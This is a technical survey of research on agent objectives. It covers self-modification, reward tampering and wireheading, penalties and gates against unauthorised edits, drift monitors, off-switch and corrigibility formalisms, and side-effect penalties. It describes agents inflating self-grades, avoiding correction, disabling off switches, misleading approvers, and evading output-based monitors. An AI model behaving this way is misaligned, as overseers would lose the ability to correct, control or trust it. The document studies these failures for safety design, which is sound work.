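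In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) ask whether a rational agent would change its own goal if it could. They represent the goal as a utility function *u*, which gives each step a value between 0 and 1 based on what has happened so far. At step *t* the agent chooses both an action in the world and its next utility function, $u_{t+1}$. In their example, a chess program finds a bug in its text interface that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

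Whether the program uses the bug depends on how it calculates the value *Q* of an action. Everitt and colleagues compare three ways:

$$Q^{\text{hedonistic}} = \mathbb{E}\left[u_{t+1}(h) + \gamma V^{\pi}(h)\right]$$

$$Q^{\text{ignorant}} = \mathbb{E}\left[u_{t}(h) + \gamma V_t^{\pi}(h)\right]$$

$$Q^{\text{realistic}} = \mathbb{E}\left[u_{t}(h) + \gamma V_t^{\pi_{t+1}}(h)\right]$$

Here *h* is the history up to and including this step, and *V* is the value of everything that follows, calculated in the same way. A hedonistic agent scores each step with the utility function it will have at that step. Ignorant and realistic agents use their current utility function, $u_t$, for the whole future. An ignorant agent predicts that its current policy π will keep choosing its actions even if it modifies itself, while a realistic agent predicts the actions of the policy $\pi_{t+1}$ that the modification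 would produce.

Suppose the coding agent's utility is the share of bugs it fixes, which is 0.6 at each step, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If the agent never changes itself, its total discounted utility is 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. It can also switch to a utility function that always returns 1. It would then have no reason to fix bugs and would stop.

| Value function | Value of keeping the goal | Value of switching | What the agent does |
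|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 | Keeps its goal |

A hedonistic agent that has switched utility functions might care only about surviving to enjoy its new utility, which could make it hard to stop. An ignorant agent might damage itself by accident, because it doesn't foresee that the damage will affect what it does later. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of modifying itself and judges the future by its present utility function.

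*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already proved that an agent that changes itself only for a strict gain will not change its utility function. The later theorem covers every optimal policy of a realistic agent, including policies that choose arbitrarily between equally good options. But "harmless" means harmless by the original goal, so if the designers specified that goal wrongly, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to fix it. It may also rewrite itself to stop exploring, because trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers expected utility.

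### How small errors compound

The theorem assumes an agent that always takes the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, drop this assumption and let each choice fall short of the best by up to ε. After *t* steps in which the agent could have modified itself, the most it can have lost is, up to a constant factor,

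$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, this is 0.01 at the first step and 1.75 at step 50. By step 67 it reaches 10, the maximum possible value. Discounting causes this growth, so an agent that discounts the future more heavily can deteriorate faster. A loss of 1.75 at step 50 counts for only 0.01 when discounted to the first step, so the agent may accept a change that leads to it.

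Imperfect knowledge doesn't have this effect. If an agent optimises perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to ε, it loses at most about 2ε/(1 − γ), or 0.2 in this example, however long it runs, because it never makes a change that scores worse under its own nearly correct utility function. These results are worst cases for an agent that can make any change at any time and that nobody corrects, so they don't predict how quickly a real agent would deteriorate. But they do show that being almost rational doesn't guarantee that an agent will approximately preserve its goal.

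### Penalties that the agent can edit away

Everitt and colleagues see no need to prevent harmful self-modification with a utility function that punishes every self-modification, because a realistic agent would not choose to make harmful changes. They add that this function would also punish useful changes, such as one that makes the agent faster without altering its behaviour, and that a utility function that permits only useful changes may be hard to write.

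Such a penalty can fail completely for a hedonistic agent. The hedonistic formula uses the new utility function $u_{t+1}$ to score even the step in which the agent makes the change. If the same edit deletes the penalty, the agent is never penalized, however large the penalty was.

A developer can improve on this by using the old reward function to score that step. The coding agent then incurs the penalty once and gains 0.4 at every later step, for a discounted total of 0.4γ/(1 − γ), or 3.6 at γ = 0.9 and 39.6 at γ = 0.99. A penalty above that total removes the net gain, provided that something outside the agent's reach detects the edit and applies the penalty.

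Everitt and colleagues warn that ordinary reinforcement learning is closer to the hedonistic case than to the realistic one, because reward that an agent obtains by tampering reinforces its actions just as any other reward does.

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) tested a very simple form of this. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on film-review classification, single-digit arithmetic and one-sentence news summaries. In the "Selfgrade" condition, the model answered and gave itself a grade between 0 and 1, which became its reward. In the "Honest" condition, it still graded itself, but the reward came from an outside measure. In the "Control" condition, it did not grade itself.

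Their theory predicts the outcome. If honest work can earn at most $r_{\text{task}}$ in one step, an agent that can always award itself 1 loses at least 1 − $r_{\text{task}}$ each time it works honestly, and gains nothing later to make up for it. On the summaries, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade condition approached 1.0 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the Control condition. Accuracy here means word overlap with a reference summary. Even a good summary scores well below 1 on this measure, so the difference between the conditions is more informative than either score alone.

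The average grade on summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and by about 0.55 when it didn't. Taking the grade out of the reward removed some of the inflation but left the model overconfident, at least by this strict measure. On film reviews, where right and wrong are clear, the gap in the Selfgrade condition was only about 0.20. A model can also learn the task while inflating its grades, as Mistral did when it got 75% of the arithmetic right but graded itself too highly.

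The experiment gave the models control of their reward, so it is not evidence that they would break into a reward channel that developers had closed. It is still relevant to measuring self-modification, because a penalty based on the coding agent's own list of its edits would encourage it to report no edits, just as a penalty on confessions encourages denial.

### A penalty triggered by sensors

*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) proposes a reward term whose value the agent can't set itself. In its example, an agent runs a car factory and gets reward for the number of cars that a sensor reports. The agent could dig up the sensor's cable and feed in false numbers. The design caps the reward from this sensor and adds a penalty when other sensors detect a breach of the agent's core. The penalty is just large enough to cancel the maximum capped reward.

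If the coding agent's reward is at most 1 per step and the discount factor γ is 0.9, its total discounted reward is at most 10, so a penalty of 10 is enough when detection is certain. If the sensors miss half of all breaches, the penalty has to be 20. If the agent can disable the sensors first, no penalty is large enough. An added reward term therefore makes the problem manageable only if the agent cannot access the sensors or the code that applies the penalty. Ordinary computer security has to prevent that access.

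The paper also rejects simply making the penalty arbitrarily huge. One reason to avoid this is that sensors make mistakes. With a penalty of a million, a 1 in 100,000 chance that a routine edit sets off a sensor lowers the coding agent's expected reward by 10, as much as it could ever earn, so it would avoid routine edits. The paper recommends that people or a semi-automated system adjust these settings after monitoring their effects.

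For a coding agent, the sensor could be a separate machine that compares the instruction file with a stored copy. It would detect any change to the file, but not whether the change was an improvement. If people judge that and decide on the penalty, the agent might want to influence them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) formally derives an agent's incentive to modify a human enforcement process that stands between it and its goal.

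### Judging the future by the current reward

Developers can instead try to remove the incentive from the objective. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward as *R*(*S*; Θ), where *S* is the state of the world and Θ stands for the settings of the reward function. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) likewise makes the reward function part of the modelled world, so that the agent or anyone else can change it. A standard agent scores each future state with the settings in force at that time, $\Theta_t$, and so gains by making them more generous. Under current-reward-function optimisation, an agent that acts at time *k* maximises

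$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\, \Theta_k)$$

where *m* is the last step. The present settings $\Theta_k$ score the whole future, so making later settings more generous adds nothing to the sum.

How the agent predicts its own later actions still matters. In the paper's grid example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function rewards rocks. Visiting the user corrects this function, and the agent can also flip its settings directly by stepping on certain tiles.

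| Objective | What the best policy does |
|---|---|
| Standard reward | Makes both rocks and diamonds pay, then collects both |
| Current reward, foreseeing that a correction would change its later actions | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Current reward, planning as if no correction would change its later actions | Neither avoids the user nor flips the settings, and collects diamonds |
| Learning what the user intends | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |

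The agent that avoids the user is the realistic agent of the 2016 paper. The agent that plans as if nothing would change its later actions has much the same blind spot as the ignorant one, and here that blind spot allows correction. The better of the two depends on whether the designers worry more about accidental damage to the reward function or about being unable to change it. They can avoid this choice with an agent that learns what the user intends, because it treats feedback as evidence about the right reward. But it ignores feedback that it mistakenly judges uninformative, and it might seek information by unwelcome means, such as forcefully interrogating the user.

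These results also assume that changing the reward function has no other use. If people can see the reward function, for example, an agent might change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate.

A language model doesn't use a stored reward function when it acts, so developers can't install this objective directly. They can get part of the effect by scoring every attempt with a copy of the tests that the agent can't reach, so that editing the visible test script doesn't raise the agent's score. This doesn't help against behaviour B, which also passes the original tests.

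### Authorised and unauthorised changes

A penalty on every change to the instruction file would also apply when the company updates the file, so training would reward the agent for preventing updates. If the penalty covers only the agent's own edits, the agent can avoid it by getting a person to make the edit. A usable penalty therefore has to depend on how a change came about.

Everitt and colleagues' definition of reward tampering suggests a way to do this. Users rely on certain conditions when they update a reward function. In the grid example, the conditions are that the agent doesn't walk around the user and doesn't step on the tiles that hold the settings. An agent tampers if it influences the reward function by causing one of these conditions to fail, regardless of the size of the change. Even a correction that reverses the whole reward is legitimate if the conditions hold.

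For the coding agent, the company could require that an employee approve every change with a digital signature the agent can't produce, that the agent not block or delay approved changes, and that the employee base each decision on honest information. The penalty applies if any of these conditions fails.

| Event | Penalty on every change | Penalty on the agent's own edits | Penalty on broken conditions |
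|---|---|---|---|
| The company updates the file | Yes | No | No |
| The agent makes an edit that an employee has approved | Yes | Yes | No |
| The agent switches off checks without approval | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The agent blocks an update | No | No | Yes |
| The agent misleads an employee into switching off checks | Yes | No | Yes |

Software can easily verify the signature. Checking that the signer was given honest information is much harder, because it requires a deception detector, which will make errors. An agent that can mislead the signer keeps most of the opportunities it had before, even if it can't forge a signature.

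### Charging for changes or blocking them

A gate tests each proposed change before it takes effect and either accepts or rejects it. The strictest version is the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful by its present utility function. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) also restrict the agent instead of penalizing it. They constrain its actions, using a constraint defined in terms of its beliefs, to remove its incentive to tamper with its reward sensor. Nobody can prove that a change to a large language model is useful in the way a Gödel machine requires, so practical gates rely on tests.

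A gate blocks a harmful change from the first attempt, however much the agent would gain from it. The agent receives a penalty only after making the change, and the penalty has no effect on its behavior until it has tried the change in training and learned from the result. This is a strong argument for using a gate against changes that disable oversight, because after such a change there may be nobody left to apply the penalty.

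A gate can wrongly accept a harmful change, and the risk grows with repeated attempts. If it accepts 1% of harmful changes and the agent proposes 100 different ones, the chance that at least one gets through is 63%. A penalty on rejected proposals would reduce the number of attempts, but it would also favour proposals that look harmless. The gate should compare every version with the original, because small losses add up if it compares each version only with the one before, as they do with a KL penalty whose reference keeps moving.

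### Monitoring repeated self-improvement

*SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) builds a monitor of this kind for a language model that repeatedly revises its work. The model, Qwen3-8B, attempts a task, receives an assessment in a new prompt, and tries again, for up to 20 cycles. The procedure it describes changes the prompt and not the weights, so it tests a mild form of self-modification, although the paper refers to an improved model after each cycle.

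The first safeguard is the Goal Drift Index, which compares the current answer with the original model's:

$$\text{GDI} = 0.38\,\Delta_{\text{semantic}} + 0.29\,\Delta_{\text{distributional}} + 0.21\,\Delta_{\text{structural}} + 0.12\,\Delta_{\text{lexical}}$$

Semantic drift is the distance between numerical representations of the two answers' meanings. Distributional drift compares whole collections of recent answers in the same way. Structural drift covers features such as length and layout, and lexical drift covers word choice. The researchers fitted the weights to human judgements of drift in a calibration set of 18 tasks with three cycles each. The run stops if the index rises above 0.44.

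The second safeguard checks explicit constraints. Code must be valid, must avoid forbidden imports and must not hard-code answers. If an answer breaks a constraint, the next prompt points this out, and the run stops if the share of satisfied constraints falls to zero. A third safeguard estimates regression risk, the probability that quality will fall well below its previous best:

$$\Phi\left(\frac{Q_{\max} - \delta - \hat{Q}}{\sigma}\right)$$

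Here $Q_{\max}$ is the best quality so far, δ is the smallest drop that matters, $\hat{Q}$ is the next cycle's quality as predicted from the recent trend, σ is the usual variation, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $Q_{\max}$ = 0.80, $\hat{Q}$ = 0.78, δ = 0.05 and σ = 0.03, the risk is Φ(−1), or 16%. The run also stops when quality has barely changed for three cycles, which counts as convergence.

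Sahoo and colleagues tested the system on 63 tasks of each of three types.

| Tasks | Quality, first to last | Relative gain | Average drift index | Constraint violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.672 → 0.795 | 18.3% | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 → 0.805 | 16.8% | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 → 0.704 | 3.8% | 0.354 | 170 |

Of the 170 violations, 91 were fabrications and 48 were overconfident claims. Repeated revision therefore worked best with constraints that were easy to check by machine, while it helped least and caused the most trouble with constraints about truth.

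The paper reports no runs without the safeguards, so it can't show that the safeguards kept drift low. Its figures also conflict. It gives the share of tasks that converged as 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another, and only the second matches its count of 173 out of 189. It also reports 3,780 cycles, which is 20 for every task, although most runs should have ended around the eighth cycle, when they converged.

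The more basic weakness of the index, shared with the KL penalty, is that it measures outputs rather than goals. Suppose the coding agent rewrites a correct fix with long explanatory comments, and the four kinds of drift, in the order of the formula, are 0.2, 0.4, 1.0 and 0.6. The index is 0.47, and the run stops. If the agent instead swaps a few lines for hard-coded outputs, with drifts of 0.05, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the index is only 0.08. The separate constraint on hard-coding might catch this, but only because someone anticipated the problem. If the index were used as a penalty term in training, the agent would mostly learn to keep its style. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model is misaligned, the index measures distance from the wrong starting point, and that a system designed to evade it might succeed.

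### Harmful changes that look like ordinary learning

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied agents that improve themselves by changing their weights, memory, tools or workflow. Safety declined with all four kinds of change, even though in most tests nobody attacked the agents or gave them harmful training data.

A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through software problems for three rounds and saved general strategies from its attempts. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code without these strategies and 54.4% with them in its prompt. Part of the drop may come from adding a lot of text about solving coding problems, since the comparison had no neutral text of similar length. In another test, an automatic search improved a workflow for ordinary programming tasks and arrived at a harmless-looking design that generates three answers and combines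 them. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, because the combining step tended to prefer the most detailed answer.

Safety declined at different speeds. In models that trained on tasks they had set themselves, it fell gradually over 200 steps. An agent in a simulated customer-service job behaved steadily until about round 60, then abruptly got worse. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it inferred that refunds bring high ratings. Testing every ten rounds would catch the gradual decline early, but the service agent could grant refunds for several rounds before the next test.

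A penalty on unauthorised edits would miss this case, because the memory is meant to store records of finished jobs. A gate that examined only the new entry would probably accept it, since the entry was true. The harm came from how the agent generalised from the entry, which shows up only when someone tests the whole agent with its memory loaded.

Simple countermeasures helped but did not restore the original level of safety. When the coding agent was prompted to treat its memories as reference material and decide for itself, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%. A short round of safety training raised one self-trained model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training. Warnings helped most with agents that imported tools from public code repositories into which the researchers had inserted malicious code. Without a warning, the best of six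 models refused only 7.3% of these tools. When prompted to assess each project's safety first, the same model refused 69%.

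## Constraints for cooperating with overseers and other agents

Testing a self-modifying agent is of little use unless someone can stop it when the results are bad. An agent rewarded for finished work, such as fixing bugs, has a reason to prevent shutdown even without a survival instinct, because it can't work or earn reward once it is off. Developers can add terms to the reward that make the agent accept correction, and others that make it consider people and agents whose interests the task reward leaves out.

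### Why uncertainty can make an agent defer

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models shutdown as a game between a human and a robot. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human, *U*, may be negative. It wants whatever is best for the human but isn't sure what *U* is. It can act at once and bypass the off switch, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce its plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

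Let π(*U*) be the probability that the human allows an action of value *U*. The robot's incentive to wait is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0)$$

A perfectly rational human allows the action exactly when *U* is positive. Waiting is then at least as good as the alternatives, and strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

Suppose the coding agent wants to deploy a patch worth 1 if it is good and −1 if it is bad, and believes it is good with probability *p*. Deploying at once is worth 2*p* − 1 on average, and waiting for a perfect reviewer is worth *p*. If the reviewer makes the wrong decision 5% of the time, waiting is worth *p* − 0.05.

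| Agent's confidence in the patch | Deploy at once | Wait for a perfect reviewer | Wait for a reviewer who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

With a perfect reviewer, the advantage of waiting shrinks from 0.30 to 0.01 as the agent grows more confident. With the fallible reviewer, it turns negative above 95% confidence, because the agent then thinks the reviewer is more likely to be wrong than it is. Bypassing the human is sometimes right, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But an agent that is wrongly confident would also bypass the human, because it makes the same calculation.

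They also study humans who make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about *U* is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

where π′ measures how strongly the human's approval responds to the action's value, and *C* is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. If approval has nothing to do with value, π′ is zero and the robot gains nothing by waiting. Shutdown is then like a lightning strike, which tells the robot nothing about what the human wants.

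*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the robot estimates the human's preferences from what the human communicates. When the human has limited rationality, the robot leaves its off switch enabled only if it remains uncertain about those preferences.

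Extra uncertainty strengthens the robot's incentive to wait but makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from, so designers can't simply make it as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Their model also assumes that the robot can learn about *U* only from the human's decision. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

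Uncertainty about the reward also has no effect on an agent that can't learn more about it, because the agent acts as if the reward were known to equal its average. Adding noise to the coding agent's test score therefore wouldn't make the agent wait for a reviewer.

### Rewarding deference directly

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) avoids this dependence on uncertainty by rewarding the agent for waiting. Its composite objective is a weighted sum of five terms. The weights in the table are examples.

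| Term | Value | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference, *U*₁ | +1 for proposing an action and waiting; −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off | α₁ = 34 |
| Switch access, *U*₂ | Minus the change in the expected probability that the off switch works | α₂ = 23 |
| Truthfulness, *U*₃ | +1 if every statement is true; −1 if any is false | α₃ = 22 |
| Low impact, *U*₄ | Minus the average change in a set of other utilities, so between −1 and 0 | α₄ = 21 |
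| Task reward, *U*₅ | Between −*B* and *B* | α₅ = 1 |

The weights must fall from each term to the next and satisfy three further conditions:

$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5$$

$$\alpha_3 > \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5$$

$$\alpha_4 > \frac{2B}{|c_{\min}|}\,\alpha_5$$

Nayebi describes $c_{\min}$ as the "smallest negative value" of the impact term, which could mean the value furthest from zero. For the proof to hold, it must be the non-zero value closest to zero, which corresponds to the mildest side effect the term can register. Suppose side effects can measure either 0.1 or 1. If $|c_{\min}|$ were 1, an impact weight of 3 would satisfy the third condition with *B* = 1, but the penalty for the milder side effect would be only 0.3, which the task reward could outweigh.

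With *B* = 1 and $|c_{\min}|$ = 0.1, the impact weight must exceed 20, so 21 is enough. The truthfulness weight must exceed 11.5, so 22 is enough. The deference weight must exceed 22 + 10.5 + 1 = 33.5. The next table shows why these weights work by comparing the best score an agent can get with each violation to the worst score it can get without that violation.

| Violation | Best score with it | Worst score without it | Margin |
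|---|---|---|---|
| Acting without approval | −34 + 22 + 1 = −11 | 34 − 22 − 21 − 1 = −10 | 1 |
| Lying while waiting for approval | 34 − 22 + 1 = 13 | 34 + 22 − 21 − 1 = 34 | 21 |
| Causing a side effect of 0.1, while waiting and truthful | 34 + 22 − 2.1 + 1 = 54.9 | 34 + 22 − 1 = 55 | 0.1 |

The switch-access term is missing from these sums because the single-round proof assumes that waiting never disables the switch, so the term is zero whenever the agent waits.

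If the mildest side effect is 0.01, the impact weight must exceed 200, and weights of 304, 203, 202, 201 and 1 satisfy all the conditions. The weights must grow without limit as harm is measured more finely, so a weighted sum can imitate a strict priority only if violations have a minimum size.

### What the theorems guarantee

Nayebi proves that, in a single round, an agent that maximises this objective exactly will always wait for approval, keep the switch working, tell the truth and avoid side effects. It pursues the task only within those limits. The theorem holds however bad the human's decisions are.

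In practice, developers would have to learn the terms from data. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ be the largest error in the learned total score in any situation, and $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$ the amount by which the agent's policy falls short of the best one. The probability of any violation is then at most

$$(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}} + 4\,\varepsilon_{\text{model}})\left(\frac{1}{\Delta_1} + \frac{1}{\Delta_2} + \frac{1}{\Delta_3}\right)$$

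where the Δs are the three margins in the table. Here the second bracket is 1 + 1/21 + 10, or about 11. If each learned term is off by at most 0.001, the weighted errors can add up to 0.101, and the bound is about 4.5 even for a perfect optimiser. Since no probability exceeds 1, this guarantees nothing. Multiplying the first four weights by ten lowers the bound to 0.37, but larger weights also magnify the errors, so raising them further in the same proportions never brings it below 0.34. The true failure rate may be much lower than the bound.

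The paper's abstract describes the permitted error as a mean-squared error, but the theorem limits the largest error anywhere. This difference matters because a detector can be accurate on average and still miss the lies a policy learns to tell, as in Cundy and Gleave's experiments.

The theorem for many rounds also covers agents that create other agents, if the new agents inherit the same five terms. It requires every margin to exceed the most that later rounds could add to the score. With the example weights and a discount factor of 0.9, later rounds could add 1,818, while the smallest margin is 0.1. Nayebi concedes in the appendix that larger weights meet this requirement only for agents that care very little about the future. If the mildest side effect is 0.1, the appendix gives the limit as a discount factor of about 0.048. The real limit is at most 0.011, because raising the impact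 weight also requires raising the weights above it. For higher discount factors, Nayebi recommends clipping the rewards but doesn't explain how to do this without also shrinking the margins.

Nayebi also proves a limit on checking agents that an attacker has altered. For any computer program, an attacker could build an agent that misbehaves if and only if the program eventually stops. A method that could always determine whether such an agent will ever misbehave could therefore determine whether any program will ever stop. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve. Developers may still be able to verify particular agents. Nayebi also offers a practical test that uses sampled runs to check for violations within a fixed number of steps. But the test passes an agent if its estimated rate of violations is below a quarter, so an agent that misbehaves in one run out of ten would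 usually pass.

The paper contains no experiments. Nayebi proposes to hard-wire the five terms. Like any penalty on self-modification, they need protection from an agent that could edit them.

### Truth tests and fallible overseers

The truthfulness term compares each statement with the actual state of the world, including parts that the agent can't observe. Like other checks against the facts, it therefore requires someone to know the truth, and it counts honest mistakes as lies. For current language models, Nayebi suggests checking statements against retrieved documents, but these wouldn't show whether a new patch works.

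Silence counts as truthful. Suppose the coding agent is 95% sure that its patch handles empty files. If it says that the patch does, its expected truthfulness score is 0.9, compared with 1 for saying nothing. At a weight of 22, speaking loses 2.2 points, and the task reward can make up at most 2. The agent will therefore make the claim only if it is more than 95.5% sure. Above that level it may speak and occasionally be wrong, which the theorem rules out. The proof replaces each false statement with a true one, but an agent can do this only if it knows which statements are false.

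The term also permits statements that are true but misleading, such as "All tests now pass". Once the agent is waiting, truthful and causing no side effects, it chooses the message that brings the most task reward, given how the human is likely to respond. Nayebi acknowledges that a truthful message can omit crucial information, and relies on the impact term to prevent irreversible harm.

When an agent defers fully to its overseer, the result depends on the overseer's decisions. In Nayebi's example, an action is worth −2 to a human, shutdown is worth −1, and the human approves everything, so a perfectly corrigible agent produces −2 every time. To guarantee a benefit, Nayebi assumes that the human switches the agent off whenever the action is worse than shutdown given the available information, and that shutdown is not harmful on average.

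In the earlier deployment example, waiting for a reviewer who errs 5% of the time loses 0.04 per patch if the agent's 99% confidence is justified. If only 60% of the patches it is 99% sure of are good, waiting is worth 0.55 per patch and deploying at once is worth 0.20. Waiting therefore protects against overconfidence at a small loss in this example, but under the theorem the agent asks for approval before every action, however trivial. A reviewer who receives hundreds of requests a day may start to approve them all.

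### Choosing a baseline for side effects

An impact penalty discourages harm that nobody thought to list. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) subtract from the reward a multiple of the distance between the current state and a baseline state. The multiple should be large enough to stop an agent from breaking a vase to save a few steps, but small enough to let it break eggs for an omelette.

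Using the starting state as the baseline, the most obvious choice, gives the agent an incentive to prevent changes that would happen without it. In one test, a simulated agent walks past a conveyor belt carrying sushi to a hungry customer. With a starting-state baseline and a penalty sensitive to the size of the change, the agent takes the sushi off the belt so that the customer can't eat it. A coding agent with this penalty might block its colleagues' updates.

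An inaction baseline compares the world with what it would have been if the agent had never acted. This removes the incentive to interfere but creates an incentive for the agent to undo its own work. Suppose the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that would otherwise fall off a belt and break. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the intact vase brings a penalty at every later step. The agent collects the reward, then puts the vase back on the belt to avoid the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

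A stepwise inaction baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at just the latest step. The agent receives one penalty for rescuing the vase and gains nothing by breaking it afterwards. But a comparison made immediately after the action misses delayed effects, such as a scheduled job deleting files next week. Designers can catch these by simulating what happens later, both after the action and after doing nothing.

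Doing nothing can be a poor baseline. If an agent driving on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. The crash would spill any coffee in the car, so the penalty doesn't count coffee that the agent spills. Nayebi's impact term raises a related problem because it assumes that inaction leaves the world unchanged. If a colleague updates the code while the coding agent works, the term may attribute the update to the agent.

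### Measuring how far the world has moved

The distance measure matters as much as the baseline. The simplest option, unreachability, penalises the agent if it can no longer get back to the baseline. It reaches its maximum after one irreversible act, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Relative reachability instead averages the loss over all possible states *s*:

$$d = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{s} \max\big(R(s_{\text{base}}; s) - R(s_{\text{now}}; s),\; 0\big)$$

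*R*(*x*; *s*) measures how easily the agent can get from *x* to *s*. It is 1 if the agent is already there, and smaller if the journey takes longer or may fail.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure how well the agent could still pursue a set of other goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, uses the reward

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

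where $Q_i$ is the most the agent could achieve on goal *i* after taking action *a*, and ∅ means doing nothing.

Suppose the coding agent could achieve 8 on restoring yesterday's data, 10 on running the service and 6 on writing documentation. A quick fix earns a task reward of 0.6 but deletes the backups, which reduces the 8 to 0. The penalty is λ × 8/24, or 0.22 at the paper's default of λ = 0.67, so the quick fix scores 0.38. A slower fix that earns 0.5 and keeps the backups scores higher.

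The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses to discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown. Suppose the agent will be turned off in two steps unless it disables its off switch. Disabling the switch increases its ability to pursue almost any goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also discourage useful changes.

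Turner and colleagues tested several designs in five small grid worlds.

| Design | Avoids trapping a crate | Avoids bumping into a person | Leaves the off switch alone | Doesn't offset | Doesn't interfere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Attainable utility, starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
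| Attainable utility, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline, losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline, gains and losses | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The design in the last row also needed to simulate nine steps ahead. Without that, the agent disabled its off switch, because acting one step before shutdown incurred a penalty of 1, when the full effect would justify about 250. The other goals could be random. In the crate world, five randomly generated reward functions were enough to prevent the side effect. Turner and colleagues infer that preserving the ability to pursue many goals tends to preserve the ability to pursue the right one, even if it isn't among them. When λ is above 1, however, the agent never finishes the task, because finishing ends the episode and with it the agent's ability to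 pursue the other goals.

These results show which incentives each design creates, but they are weak evidence about larger systems. The agents that looked ahead had perfect models of their tiny worlds. Krakovna and colleagues also chose the penalty coefficient for each world using the designers' true measure of performance, which an agent's developers often can't observe.

For language-model agents, a narrower test may be more practical. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) checks whether agents take actions the user did not authorise, such as changing the wrong calendar entry or emailing the wrong person. Across 2,211 runs with 11 leading models, 15.2% included such an action, as did 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rate was 38.8% on ambiguous requests and averaged 8.4% on the others. Someone has to list the authorised actions for this test, but it does not require a general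 theory of impact.

### Fairness between agents

Impact penalties discourage an agent from damaging its environment, but they don't make it share the benefits or burdens of a job with other agents. *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment* (Orzan, Acar and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple game to study this problem. Two players each have 4 coins, which they can keep or put into a shared pool. The game multiplies the pool by *f* and divides it equally between them. With *f* = 1.5, the payoffs are as follows:

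| | Other player contributes | Other player keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute | 6 | 3 |
| Keep | 7 | 4 |

Each player earns 1 more by keeping the coins, whatever the other does, so two selfish players earn 4 each when they could have earned 6 each.

One remedy is to make agents dislike unequal rewards. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapt a formula from behavioural economics:

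$$U_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha_i}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\max(r_j - r_i, 0) - \frac{\beta_i}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\max(r_i - r_j, 0)$$

Here $r_i$ is agent *i*'s own reward and *N* is the number of agents. The coefficient α sets the penalty for earning less than others, a crude model of envy, and β sets the penalty for earning more, a crude model of guilt.

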